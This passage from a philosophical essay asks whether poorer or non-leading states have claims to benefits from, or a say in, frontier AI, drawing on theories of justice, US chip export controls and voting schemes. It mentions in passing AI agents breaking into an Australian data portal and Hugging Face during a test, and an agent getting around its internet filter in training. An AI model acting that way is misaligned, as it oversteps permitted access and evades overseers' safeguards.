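The second argument doesn't depend on need. Act consequentialists hold that people must always do whatever produces the best overall results, which plainly requires developers to spread the benefits of AI widely. Many philosophers think this demands too much, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a weaker principle, that people ought to do something extraordinarily good when it takes little sacrifice. This principle also supports benefiting people who already have enough, so the claim has no upper limit of the kind that human rights have.

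One objection is that frontier models are extremely expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be measured against the size of the benefit, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters. In the case of the fever service, extending the model to the clinics may be cheap once the company has trained it for its other customers. Training a new frontier model for Malawi's sake would be very expensive, and the objection is serious in that case.

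#### The circumstances of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and children don't choose where they are born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that those who are better off should use technology to narrow the gap.

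They focus on technology rather than money because access to major technologies shapes people's opportunities for decades, and because rich countries are not making the transfers that might serve the same purpose. They have a weaker answer for someone who doubts that unfairness creates any duties when nobody has done wrong and the parties share no institutions. They reply that fairness matters a great deal in ordinary moral life and that a duty of justice can have more than one ground, but this would not persuade Nagel.

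In the earlier example of 300 units per person against 25, the outsider is owed nothing more under the human-rights argument once all its people have enough. An advocate of beneficence would ask whether the leading state could raise the 25 with little sacrifice. A luck egalitarian would object to the gap. Only the human-rights argument stays within humanitarian aid as Nagel understands it. The argument from beneficence goes beyond serious need, although it need not imply that outsiders are entitled to the benefit. The luck egalitarian's argument from birth makes a comparative claim of justice, which the supposition at the start of this discussion rules out.

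### Capabilities

Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, instead measure what people lack using Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. If two clinics received the same model but only one had electricity and a nurse who could read the model's language, only that clinic could treat more children. Counting the resources each clinic received would miss this difference.

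Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that a just world would bring everyone up to a threshold level of each. Like a human-rights claim, this standard is met once everyone has enough. But control over one's environment includes some control over the political choices that govern one's life. On this view, a country could have excellent AI-run clinics and still fall short, because having some control over one's life is part of a decent life.

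Nussbaum also proposes ten principles for the world as a whole, including that rich countries should give a substantial part of their income to poorer ones, that multinational companies should promote capabilities wherever they operate, and that everyone should respect national sovereignty within limits. Sahebi and Formosa argue that present practice falls well short. They expect medical AI to be expensive and designed for patients in well-equipped hospitals. They also object that the EU, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China set rules for AI that other countries have to live with but had little or no part in making.

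Their evidence is better on particular harms and gaps than on the overall balance. They don't measure how far AI has moved anyone above or below a threshold, and they accept that the thresholds are hard to set. Susan Moller Okin thought the list reflected Western, liberal and educated ideas of a good life, and Sen objected that communities should work out such lists through public discussion. If Sen is right, a developer can't find out what it owes Malawians without involving them.

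Still, it is unclear how much control over frontier AI this yields. A Malawian can have considerable control over the choices that govern her life if her own government is democratic and can regulate what enters the country. Sahebi and Formosa recommend assessing, before deployment, how AI systems would affect people's capabilities, especially in health care, education and employment. Malawi could reasonably expect to contribute to such an assessment of the fever service, but the assessment would come after the company had decided to train the model.

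### From aid to consultation

Even without Nussbaum's list, there are practical reasons to give recipients a hearing. The first is that they know what they need. A nurse in a village clinic may know far less about fever than the developer, but the nurse knows which drugs the clinic runs out of in the rainy season and whether parents will come back for a second visit. A model that keeps recommending a drug nobody has won't save many children.

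Singer gives a reason to doubt that this requires a say. He thought expert observers in Bengal could direct aid there almost as effectively as people could help someone on their own street. The company could likewise hire Malawian doctors, visit clinics and run a trial without consulting the government, and those doctors might know more than the minister. But experts who learn what patients need by asking them are already consulting them, and a developer that skips this will probably do a worse job. Since the duty is to help effectively, it includes a duty to consult whenever help would otherwise go wrong. The same reasoning doesn't require the company to accept bad advice, so it doesn't support a claim to a vote.

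Malawi's government also has the stronger power to refuse to license the service for use in its own clinics. This veto over deployment in Malawi comes from the country's authority over its own territory, and a country with no humanitarian claim has the same power within its own borders.

The other practical reason is that the company might withdraw the service. Suppose 1,000 children a year die of fever in the districts concerned, and the service reduces this to 700. After three years it has saved 900 lives, but the nurses have stopped using their old checklists and the ministry has cut the training course. If the company ends the service overnight, deaths might rise to 1,100 in the following year, more than before the service began. With a year's notice, the ministry could restart the course and keep deaths to 1,000, so being informed would save 100 lives. If the company had consulted Malawi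 at the outset, the ministry might have asked to keep a working copy of the model, and deaths could have stayed near 700.

The cut-off of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that withdrawal is a realistic threat. On Shue's account, a service that can be withdrawn in this way would fall short of an enjoyed right. But a ten-year contract with a notice period would protect the clinics quite well without a continuing say, and once the company had signed it, Malawi would have a claim based on a promise.

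The UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development entitles all peoples to participate in, contribute to and enjoy development. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) cites the declaration but notes that this right is more contested than the right to share in scientific advances. The right to development would support Malawi's part in deciding how its health service uses AI, but reading it as a right to take part in decisions at a company in California would stretch it a long way.

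### Do these reasons reach training?

Humanitarian claims bear to some extent on how frontier AI is developed. A model that hardly understands Chichewa, a language many Malawians speak, may be of little use to a mother describing her child's symptoms. Sahebi and Formosa cite tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT translated worse and made up more information in languages with little online text, such as Javanese, than in French. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the example shows that choices about training data can determine who benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply the Central Claim to design as well as deployment, and favour developing applications together with people markets have served badly.

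So a developer that intends to meet Malawi's needs has reason to ask about languages, local diseases and test cases before it finishes training a model. It could often ask later, because developers can adapt a finished model with further training at a fraction of the original cost. Either way, Malawi would be advising on what the model should be able to do for Malawian patients.

Malawi's humanitarian claim is to effective treatment, which doesn't in itself give it control over whether developers train a frontier model or at what scale. If an older or smaller model can advise the nurse well enough, the claim can be met without frontier AI, and Malawi's need gives it no reason to be heard about the next training run. If only a frontier model will do, Malawi has a strong interest in the run going ahead, but the developer can take that interest into account without giving Malawi any control.

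The same goes for a pause. Suppose the company wants to stop training for six months because it is worried about safety, and 50 children will die because the delay holds up an improved fever service. On Singer's principle, those deaths count heavily against the pause unless the danger is comparably bad. The Malawian health ministry can help the company estimate how many children will die, but its patients' need doesn't give it any knowledge of how dangerous the model is.

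Humanitarian claims secure even less for Australia, because Australians in serious need can turn first to their own rich government. Such claims also don't cover Australia's complaint about the agents that entered its data portal, since that complaint was not about a failure to help.

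## Coercion and contribution as grounds of a shared order

Any claim Australia has to a say must rest on something other than need. On the narrow view, a claim of justice requires a shared order, and Nagel thinks only a common state provides one. Other philosophers agree that justice depends on how people are related, but think the relevant relationship is coercion or cooperation. In AI, both already cross borders. American law restricts what a Malaysian company may do with chips it has bought and installed, and a frontier model depends on machines, metals, labour and text from much of the world.

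### Blake on coercion

Michael Blake's "Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy" (2001) starts from the idea that everyone is entitled to live autonomously, choosing their own plans from a decent range of options. Coercion interferes with this because a threat replaces a person's will with someone else's. So whoever coerces a person needs a justification that the person could accept.

States coerce their members when they collect taxes, enforce contracts and decide by law who owns what. Blake thinks states can justify having such laws, since few people could carry out any plans without them, but they also have to justify the particular laws they pick. Suppose one tax code leaves a cleaner with 20 units and another would leave her with 30. She can ask why the state forces the first on her, and pointing out that 20 is enough to live on doesn't answer her. This is why Blake thinks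 coercion makes it matter how a state's members fare relative to one another. On his view, a foreigner who doesn't live under those laws can complain only if she has too little to live autonomously.

Nagel adds that the state must act in the name of the people it coerces. Blake doesn't need this condition. He accepts that countries coerce foreigners and thinks they must justify it when they do. But he doesn't think such coercion gives foreigners a claim to equal shares, because it doesn't fix their whole legal and economic position the way their own state's laws do.

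### Whom the US chip rules bind

The United States has been tightening export controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022, largely to keep Chinese companies from building frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By autumn 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship such chips to about 40 countries, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. They also needed one to supply any company headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operated. The policy on China itself had loosened somewhat in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. One condition is that shipments of a product to China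 and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

A further rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt in those countries if the shipments are reported. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

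The new rule also covers data centres everywhere, because a Chinese company can rent American chips over the internet without importing any. A data centre now needs a licence if it provides companies from China, Macau or an embargoed country with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small amount by frontier standards. The embargoed countries have little in common where AI is concerned. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Haiti, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among them.

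Not all of this coerces foreigners. When the US government bars Nvidia from selling to a Malaysian company, it threatens to punish Nvidia, not the Malaysian company, although losing the purchase may hurt that company badly.

The case is different for a Malaysian company that already owns its chips and rents them to Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules. A company that relied on this advice now has 90 days to get a licence, or it faces restrictions on future supplies. The company did not accept this condition by buying American technology, because the Bureau introduced it after the purchase. This looks like coercion in Blake's sense, and it concerns the use of Malaysian property on Malaysian soil.

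The Bureau also threatens governments, saying that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the Bureau will consider how well each of the five countries' governments cooperates on enforcement when it decides on licences. Singapore and Malaysia responded quickly. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check companies there but noted that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply.

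### What the coerced can ask for

On Blake's account, the United States owes the Malaysian company a justification. The Bureau's reason is that China could use the chips for weapons, espionage and hacking. Malaysians might well accept this as a reason for some controls, but the exemption for American companies is harder to defend to them. According to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, regional cloud companies that are not American-owned need a licence for new advanced chips, and governments and research institutes that want their own chips will also be affected. Two data centres on the same street in Malaysia, with the same customers, would face different rules because of who owns them. An American parent company is easier for the US government to punish, but the government could get much of the same assurance by inspecting the Malaysian company.

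It is less clear that justifying a law to people requires giving them a say. Blake asks whether people could reasonably reject a law, and a careful official in Washington could try to answer that without consulting any Malaysians. But she might get it wrong, because she may not know how the rule affects a Malaysian company or what safeguards the company could offer instead. That is a good reason to consult the people under the rule. The Bureau invites comments for 60 days, including from foreign companies and governments, but the rule was already in force when that period began.

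The coercion test therefore supports giving some consultation on chip controls to states whose companies the United States actually restrains, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil. Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there, so Singapore's stake is smaller than the revenue figure suggests. The test does not support giving any of these states a vote or an equal share of the chips. It gives Malawi very little claim to a say, since a rule on large data centres hardly constrains a country without them.

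A claim based on coercion also doesn't cover most of the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic make. American law stops Malaysian companies from buying enough chips to train a large model, so Malaysia could claim a hearing on that restriction. But OpenAI doesn't force Malaysians to do anything when it trains a model in Texas.

### Julius's objection

Nagel would not grant the coerced even this much. The Bureau justifies its rule on grounds of American security and foreign policy, and it doesn't claim to speak for Malaysians or ask them to regard the rule as their own. His condition is therefore not met, however heavily the rule burdens them. Malaysia's trade minister did speak for Malaysians when he told operators to comply, but on Nagel's account that gives them a claim against their own government.

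A. J. Julius objects in "Nagel's Atlas" (2006) that this condition lets a power escape the demands of justice by no longer claiming to act for the people it coerces. Under it, a ruler who told his subjects that he governed purely for his own benefit would owe them less than one who professed to serve them. Julius thinks this is backwards, since openly selfish coercion should be harder to justify.

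The chip rules fit his objection quite well. By Nagel's reasoning, the Bureau would have come closer to owing Malaysians fair terms if it had presented the same rule as a measure for the safety of all humanity and asked companies everywhere to support it for that reason. Because the Bureau presented it as a measure for American security, Nagel's reasoning implies that it owes them only respect for their basic rights. Yet the Malaysian company faces the same licence and penalty either way.

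Nagel can reply that coercion claiming no authority may be wrong in a more basic way, and that the remedy would then be to stop it. A robbery victim has a claim to get her money back, and it would be odd to offer her a vote on how the robber spends it. If the United States has no right to tell a Malaysian data centre whom to serve, it should stop doing so, and Malaysia doesn't need a say in US decisions.

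This works for coercion that ought to end. Most people who favour the chip rules think they ought to stay, because a powerful model in hostile hands could be very dangerous. If they are right, the United States cannot meet the Malaysian complaint by withdrawing, and the obvious alternative is to give Malaysians reasons and listen to their objections. Julius seems to have the better argument here. But he shows only that a coercer still has obligations when it doesn't say whom it represents, not that it owes foreigners everything it owes its own citizens.

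### Beitz and Sangiovanni on cooperation

Rawls held that the principles of justice govern a cooperative scheme, and for simplicity he treated each society as closed. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), the American political theorist Charles Beitz replied that no society is closed. Countries trade, invest in one another and live under common monetary rules, and these arrangements create and distribute benefits and burdens. If cooperation makes principles of justice apply, they apply across the world. Beitz thought that people behind the veil of ignorance should not know their nationality either, and that they would choose the difference principle for the whole world.

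Barry objected that trade is not the kind of cooperation that makes countries owe each other fair shares of everything they have. Two countries that exchange wheat for steel may both gain without becoming partners in a joint enterprise. Beitz later put less weight on trade and more on the moral capacities that all people have, whether or not they deal with one another.

Andrea Sangiovanni's "Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State" (2007) offers a more demanding test. He thinks citizens owe one another equality because, by paying taxes and obeying the law, they together supply the goods everyone needs to live a life of their own, such as safety, secure property and a working legal system. To show that coercion isn't the source of the obligation, he imagines a state that loses its police and army in an attack while its people go on obeying the law and paying their taxes. It seems they would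 still owe one another a fair society.

On Sangiovanni's view, no international body supplies these goods to individuals as a state does. Even the strongest rely on states to collect money and enforce rules. So people in different countries don't owe one another equality, but they may owe one another something more limited if they produce some other good together. Whether this applies to AI depends on what the world produces together when a company builds an AI system.

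### The supply chain of one system

The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in November 2022 is far behind today's frontier, but the public knows more about how it was built than about how newer systems were. OpenAI trained the model behind it in Microsoft's data centres, on chips that the American company Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. TSMC projects circuit patterns onto silicon with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which use lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon. Each processor also needs very fast memory, which in those years came mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

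The metals come from still other countries. China refines nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its rare earths, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines much of its tantalum, which goes into small components on circuit boards. Traders mix ore from many mines, so nobody could tell whether a particular server contains Congolese metal.

OpenAI also hired Sama, a company with staff in Kenya, to label passages describing violence and abuse so that a filter could learn to detect them. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for this work, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Finally, the model learned from a vast amount of text by people who had mostly never heard of OpenAI. About 93% of the words in the training data for GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descended, were English.

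For Beitz, this chain is only one part of a world economy that already connects nearly everyone, so a person's claim would not depend on having helped to build ChatGPT. A Malawian farmer whose prices depend on world markets would have as good a claim as a Kenyan labeller, and a better one if she is poorer. If Beitz is right about trade, cooperation supports a share for the world's worst-off people but not for rich Australians. Even then, the difference principle gives nobody a vote, because it concerns what people receive.

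Sangiovanni's test gives a narrower result. ASML and TSMC sell Americans a product at a very profitable price, but they do not supply them with courts or police. On his view, the participants owe one another a fair return on what they make together, which could mean better pay for the labellers in Kenya and the miners in Congo. The Dutch have much more leverage than the Congolese because their machines are close to irreplaceable, but this does not give them a better complaint about fairness.

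### Have the contributors already been paid?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that contributors to AI have a claim even after its suppliers have been paid. One of their two remaining arguments for the Central Claim, that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technologies, concerns the "global tree of knowledge", the stock of ideas, methods and data built up over thousands of years. Modern AI depends on the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole, and on much research funded by taxpayers in many countries. Canada, for example, funded work on neural networks in the early 2000s, when few others were interested.

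Their argument has a historical part and a contemporary part. The historical part is that science is a practice each generation inherits and adds to, and one of its norms is that people who draw on common knowledge should contribute to it in turn. They usually do this by publishing their results. But some AI research is too dangerous to publish, and publication alone does little for people who cannot use the research, so developers may have to contribute useful services or money instead.

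Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, denied that people generally have to pay for benefits they happen to receive. If my neighbours set up a loudspeaker and play music I enjoy, they can't charge me for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies, unlike the listener, actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. This seems right, but it shows only that the companies owe something, not how much.

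The contemporary part concerns the teachers, miners, taxpayers and infrastructure workers who support research today. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that what the industry has already paid them through wages, taxes and purchases counts as a return, but doubt that it is a fair one for everyone. They argue that everyone who contributes should get something back, and that those who contribute a lot should get more than a little.

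The reply works better for some contributors than for others. It works well for ASML, which negotiated its prices from a strong position. It works less well for the Kenyan labellers, who took home between about a tenth and a sixth of the hourly rate that OpenAI paid Sama. Some of the difference covered offices and managers, and Sama would say that the workers accepted the terms. But people can voluntarily accept unfair pay, particularly when they have few other options. The reply hardly works at all for people whose text OpenAI used without paying them. A company could say that it merely read what they had made public, but it couldn't then also claim to have paid them.

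Contribution is an awkward basis for claims meant to help the poorest countries. If payments followed the amount of text each person contributed, most of the money would go to people who write in English, many of whom live in rich countries, and writers of Chichewa would get almost nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so it is more practical to make sure that everyone benefits. That is sensible among people who have all contributed something. But they admit that a universal claim may need a further premise, such as common ownership of the world's natural resources, to include fishers and farmers on remote islands who may have contributed nothing.

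So the argument from knowledge supports a share, most strongly for unpaid and badly paid contributors, but not a say. A newspaper's paper supplier doesn't get to choose the headlines, even if the newspaper underpaid it, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't suggest otherwise. A contributor could ask for a say in exchange for its contribution, as a mining country might when it negotiates its next contract, but its claim would then come from the agreement.

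### The rules of the world economy

In their last argument, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the world economy involves large-scale cooperation, that treaties and sanctions enforce its rules, and that it shapes people's lives without their having chosen it. Within a country, features like these make people demand a justification for how the economy works. If the same features exist worldwide, people everywhere can demand one too, whether or not they contributed to AI.

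Philosophers disagree about what justice would require. Beitz and Simon Caney would apply much the same principles globally as within a state, while Cohen and Sabel and David Miller defend less demanding ones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the present economy fails to meet even the weaker standards. Some 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children have stunted growth. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh blame this partly on trade rules that protect industries in rich countries, and on laws that make it hard to hold multinational companies responsible for what they do abroad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Pogge goes further and argues that rich countries harm the poor by imposing an order that predictably keeps them poor when feasible reforms would not.

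Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think AI companies should help to put this right because they have profited from the unfair rules and because their technology could do a lot of good. A critic might answer that governments should fix the trade rules instead. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would agree that governments should change them, but they don't think companies with the means to help can wait until that happens. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes AI one of several ways to meet an obligation created by the whole economy. A country that was compensated with fair access to farm markets might have little left to claim from OpenAI.

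Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the argument only to support a claim to a share of the benefits, but it can also support a claim to a say. If the rules of the economy need a justification that people under them could accept, those people have good reason to want a part in writing them. This would apply to Malawi as much as to Malaysia, and more clearly than to Australia, which already has some weight in trade negotiations. The say would cover the rules of trade, patents and export controls, but it would cover the release of a model like Astra only if such releases came under common rules.

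### Pax Silica as an order with members

For some states, a more definite shared order may be taking shape around AI supply chains. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group for cooperation on minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) lists seven founding signatories (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and counts 25 by August 2026. The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

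The San Francisco declaration on guarding supply chains, which ten of the participants signed on 15 November, comes closest to describing a common enterprise. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls protection "a shared endeavor" and says that each participant is safer when all of them are vigilant. It also provides for working groups, including proposed ones on supply chain cooperation and AI security.

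The Pax Silica declaration refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own laws and answers to its own people. The arrangement is therefore not a shared order in Nagel's sense. Nor does it supply the basic goods that make fellow citizens equals in Sangiovanni's account. But its members have undertaken to work together to provide a secure supply of chips and the inputs to them. If Singapore inspects its ports and prosecutes smugglers, American companies benefit. Singapore can then fairly expect a reasonable return, such as reliable access to the chips it is helping to protect.

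On the same day as the declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new chip rule that put Singapore on the list of five countries that now need licences (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Singapore answered that it was a trusted business hub and was discussing the details with US officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, the two governments agreed to work on arrangements for continued access.

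Israel signed the declaration too, but under the new rule Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized", and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those without separate approval. The United States may have had good reasons for both decisions. One Singaporean company, Megaspeed, has been under scrutiny over allegations that it funnelled Nvidia chips to China, though it says its business is lawful. But partners who help guard a supply chain have a fair claim to be consulted on such rules beforehand, and Singapore's claim is stronger than that of a state that has promised nothing. Membership still gives Singapore no part in deciding what OpenAI trains, because the members have not committed to building frontier models together.

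Pax Silica could make matters worse for non-members. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil did not sign the San Francisco declaration, yet the chip rule binds their companies as it binds Singapore's. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose mines supply the electronics industry, did not sign either, and its companies fall into the same restricted category as China's when they want to rent computing power on a large scale. If only members of an order have claims of justice, the United States can decide who has those claims by choosing whom to admit, and it has most reason to admit states with something it needs.

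### Abizadeh on conditions and means

Arash Abizadeh thinks the argument from membership confuses what principles of justice regulate with who can appeal to them. Rawls held that these principles apply to what he called the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, legal and economic institutions. In "Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion" (2007), Abizadeh argues that it does not follow that only people who already share such institutions have claims of justice.

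Abizadeh distinguishes several roles that shared institutions might play. They might be a condition for claims of justice to exist, part of what a just relationship consists in, or a means of bringing one about. Their absence releases people from claims of justice only in the first case. In the other two, people who lack the institutions may have a claim that someone should create them.

Both kinds of claim arise in AI. If several governments set up a common office to report AI incidents, they can make claims about how to divide its costs fairly only once it exists, so the office is a condition of those claims. But if Australia deserves a warning when an American company's AI agents break into Australian computers, the office is a means of giving that warning, and the United States would owe it even if no office had been set up.

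Abizadeh also considers whether the basic structure matters because it is coercive. If it does, he argues, justice is not confined to fellow citizens, because states also coerce outsiders, most obviously by keeping them out at the border. The chip rules are another example, and they reach well past the border. Coercion would then give a Malaysian company a claim even if it shared no institutions with the United States.

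Nagel can resist part of this, because he thinks the demand for fairness arises from the relationship between citizens. Abizadeh's distinction doesn't refute that view, but it means Nagel has to argue for it. He can't conclude that there is no global justice merely because there is no world government.

Abizadeh's argument helps non-leading states outside Pax Silica because it means the leading states cannot cite the lack of common rules on frontier AI as proof that they owe outsiders no part in making such rules. But it does not establish what Brazil or Malawi has a claim to. If institutions are a means of justice, something other than the institutions must create the claim. Coercion can create one where American rules restrain a Brazilian company, and unpaid or underpaid work can create a claim to a share of the proceeds. Neither gives Brazil or Malawi a claim to take part in OpenAI's decision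 whether to train a new model in the United States.

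## Whether being affected gives a right to decide

The all-affected principle could more directly give Brazil or Malawi a claim to a say in how frontier AI is developed. Under this principle, people should have a say in any decision that affects their interests. A Malawian would only need to show that the decision to train or release a model affects her life, not that Americans coerce her or that she helped to build the model.

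Warren (2017) traces the idea that being affected gives a right to decide to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. He says the idea appeals to people today because those without a say are likely to face forces they can hardly control.

### Why the principle needs no shared order

Fung and Gray observe that many theories of democracy start from citizens who already share a state. That leaves open who should belong to the group. The members can't settle this by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote. The all-affected principle bases membership on who is affected by a decision, whether or not those people already share an institution. If an American decision affects Kenyans and no common institution exists, that is a reason to create one.

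In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political theorist Robert Goodin explains that national electorates once made sense because people dealt most often, most deeply and most predictably with those who lived nearby. In Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853, nearly everyone affected by Japanese decisions lived in Japan, so giving residents the vote would have satisfied the principle that those affected should have a say. States now affect distant people by waging war or dumping farm surpluses abroad, and Goodin concludes that geography has become a poor guide to who should vote. AI supports his conclusion, since an agent run from California can enter an Australian portal as easily as a Californian one.

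Angell and Huseby (2020) point out that a full version of the principle has to specify which interests count, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them.

### Goodin's route to including everyone

Goodin took up the last of these questions in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Whom a decision affects depends on what the deciders choose.
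2. What they choose depends on who the deciders are.
3. So nobody can first find out whom the decision will affect and then give those people the vote.
4. The way out is to include everyone whom any possible choice might affect.
5. A body that may choose anything might affect anyone.

Suppose a panel has to choose between training a model that is good at hacking and one that only translates. If it picks the translation model, Australian government networks face no new danger. Whether the decision affects Australians' security therefore depends on how the panel votes, and after the vote it is too late to include them in the decision.

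Macdonald's *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* quotes Goodin's conclusion that we should in principle "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Goodin called this wildly impractical. In *Global democracy* (2010), he added that wide voting rights came late within countries too, so making decision-makers accountable to some outsiders could come first. Macdonald objects that the argument no longer depends much on who is affected, because a cosmopolitan who thinks everyone matters equally could reach the same result without considering who is affected.

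The fifth step is the weakest when applied to AI. A parliament can take up almost any subject, but a panel that may only approve or refuse one training run can't change Kenyan land law. This narrow agenda limits whom the panel might affect, but perhaps not by much for a frontier model, because the company will sell the model across much of the world and hackers could use it against almost any country.

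### The rival view: only those subject to a decision

On the all-subjected principle, only people whom a law or authority binds are entitled to a part in making it. An American tax cut may draw investment out of Canada, but it doesn't bind Canadians, so they get no vote on it. The principle is close to Nagel's position and seems to keep the electorate small.

Giving a vote only to people who are subject to a law would still include some foreigners. Goodin notes that states apply some of their laws to foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Under this principle, those foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws. The American rule that restricts whom a Malaysian data centre may serve is a newer example of a law applied abroad.

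In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius argue that even the best account of being subject to a law has serious difficulties. They suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected. This would explain why subjection matters but give up the sharp limit that makes the all-subjected principle attractive.

The two principles give different results for a training run in Texas. OpenAI gives no orders to anyone abroad when it trains a model, so on the all-subjected principle no foreigner gets a vote. Americans have an indirect vote through Congress. On the all-affected principle, foreigners count if the run itself can affect them. The incidents of 2026 suggest that it can, since the agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test, and another agent got around its internet filter during training. A run that stayed isolated and never led to a release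 would affect outsiders much less.

Suppose OpenAI sells the finished model in Australia. Nobody there has to buy it, and Australian law governs the sale. On the all-subjected principle, voting in Australian elections already gives Australians the say they are owed. On the all-affected principle, they also have a claim to take part in OpenAI's decision. They would have this claim even if OpenAI sold the model only to Americans, because an American customer could use it to attack an Australian hospital.

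### Power in proportion to stakes

If everyone has one vote, a person whom a release might ruin has no more say than one who would barely notice it. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue instead that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a person's stake as the difference that the options make to her interests, meaning how well her life goes and not just her income. Feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give her a stake. Under their principle, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election. People with no stake get no power, which is why a town decides on its own park. They also think the principle calls for some kind of world government, because many decisions now have worldwide consequences.

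They defend the principle partly on grounds of respect and autonomy. If people with little at stake can outvote those with a great deal, the latter have less control over their own lives. They also prove a small theorem about results. Each voter's weight in a choice between options *x* and *y* is

|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|,

where *I* measures how well the voter's interests fare under an option and *f* is a function that gives extra units less value the better off someone already is. If *f* is the square root, a rich person who goes from 100 to 121 gains 1, and so does a poor person who goes from 4 to 9. Their votes count equally, although the rich person gains 21 units and the poor person only 5. If everyone votes for their own interests, the winning option is the one with the higher total of these adjusted values.

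The weights also prevent majority decisions from forming a cycle. With equal votes, one majority may prefer release to delay, another delay to cancellation, and a third cancellation to release. Under the theorem, each voter has a separate weight for each pair of options, and the results always fit a single ranking.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote would still be needed even if somebody could measure stakes this well, because knowing how much a decision matters to people doesn't reveal which option they favour. They also oppose giving experts extra votes. OpenAI knows far more about Astra than Malawi's government does, which is a reason to listen carefully to OpenAI but not to give it more votes.

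### Three states vote on a release

Suppose states A, B and C vote on whether a company must delay a release by six months. The total stakes of their people are 50, 30 and 20, and their populations are 10, 30 and 60 million. Each state casts all its votes the same way, and a delay needs more than half of the votes. The table shows the votes for and against a delay when only one state wants it.

| State that wants the delay | Equal votes | Votes by stake | Votes by population (millions) |
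|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2, release | 50–50, tie | 10–90, release |
| B | 1–2, release | 30–70, release | 30–70, release |
| C | 1–2, release | 20–80, release | 60–40, delay |

If A, B and C have equal votes, A loses even though it has as much at stake as B and C together. If votes are allocated by population, C can impose a delay by itself even though it has the least at stake. The average person in A has fifteen times as much at stake as the average person in C, but under this rule both have equal weight.

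Weighting votes by stake produces a tie when only A votes for a delay. The release then goes ahead because the rules require a majority for a delay. If they had required a majority for a release, A would have got its delay, so whoever wrote that rule would have decided the outcome.

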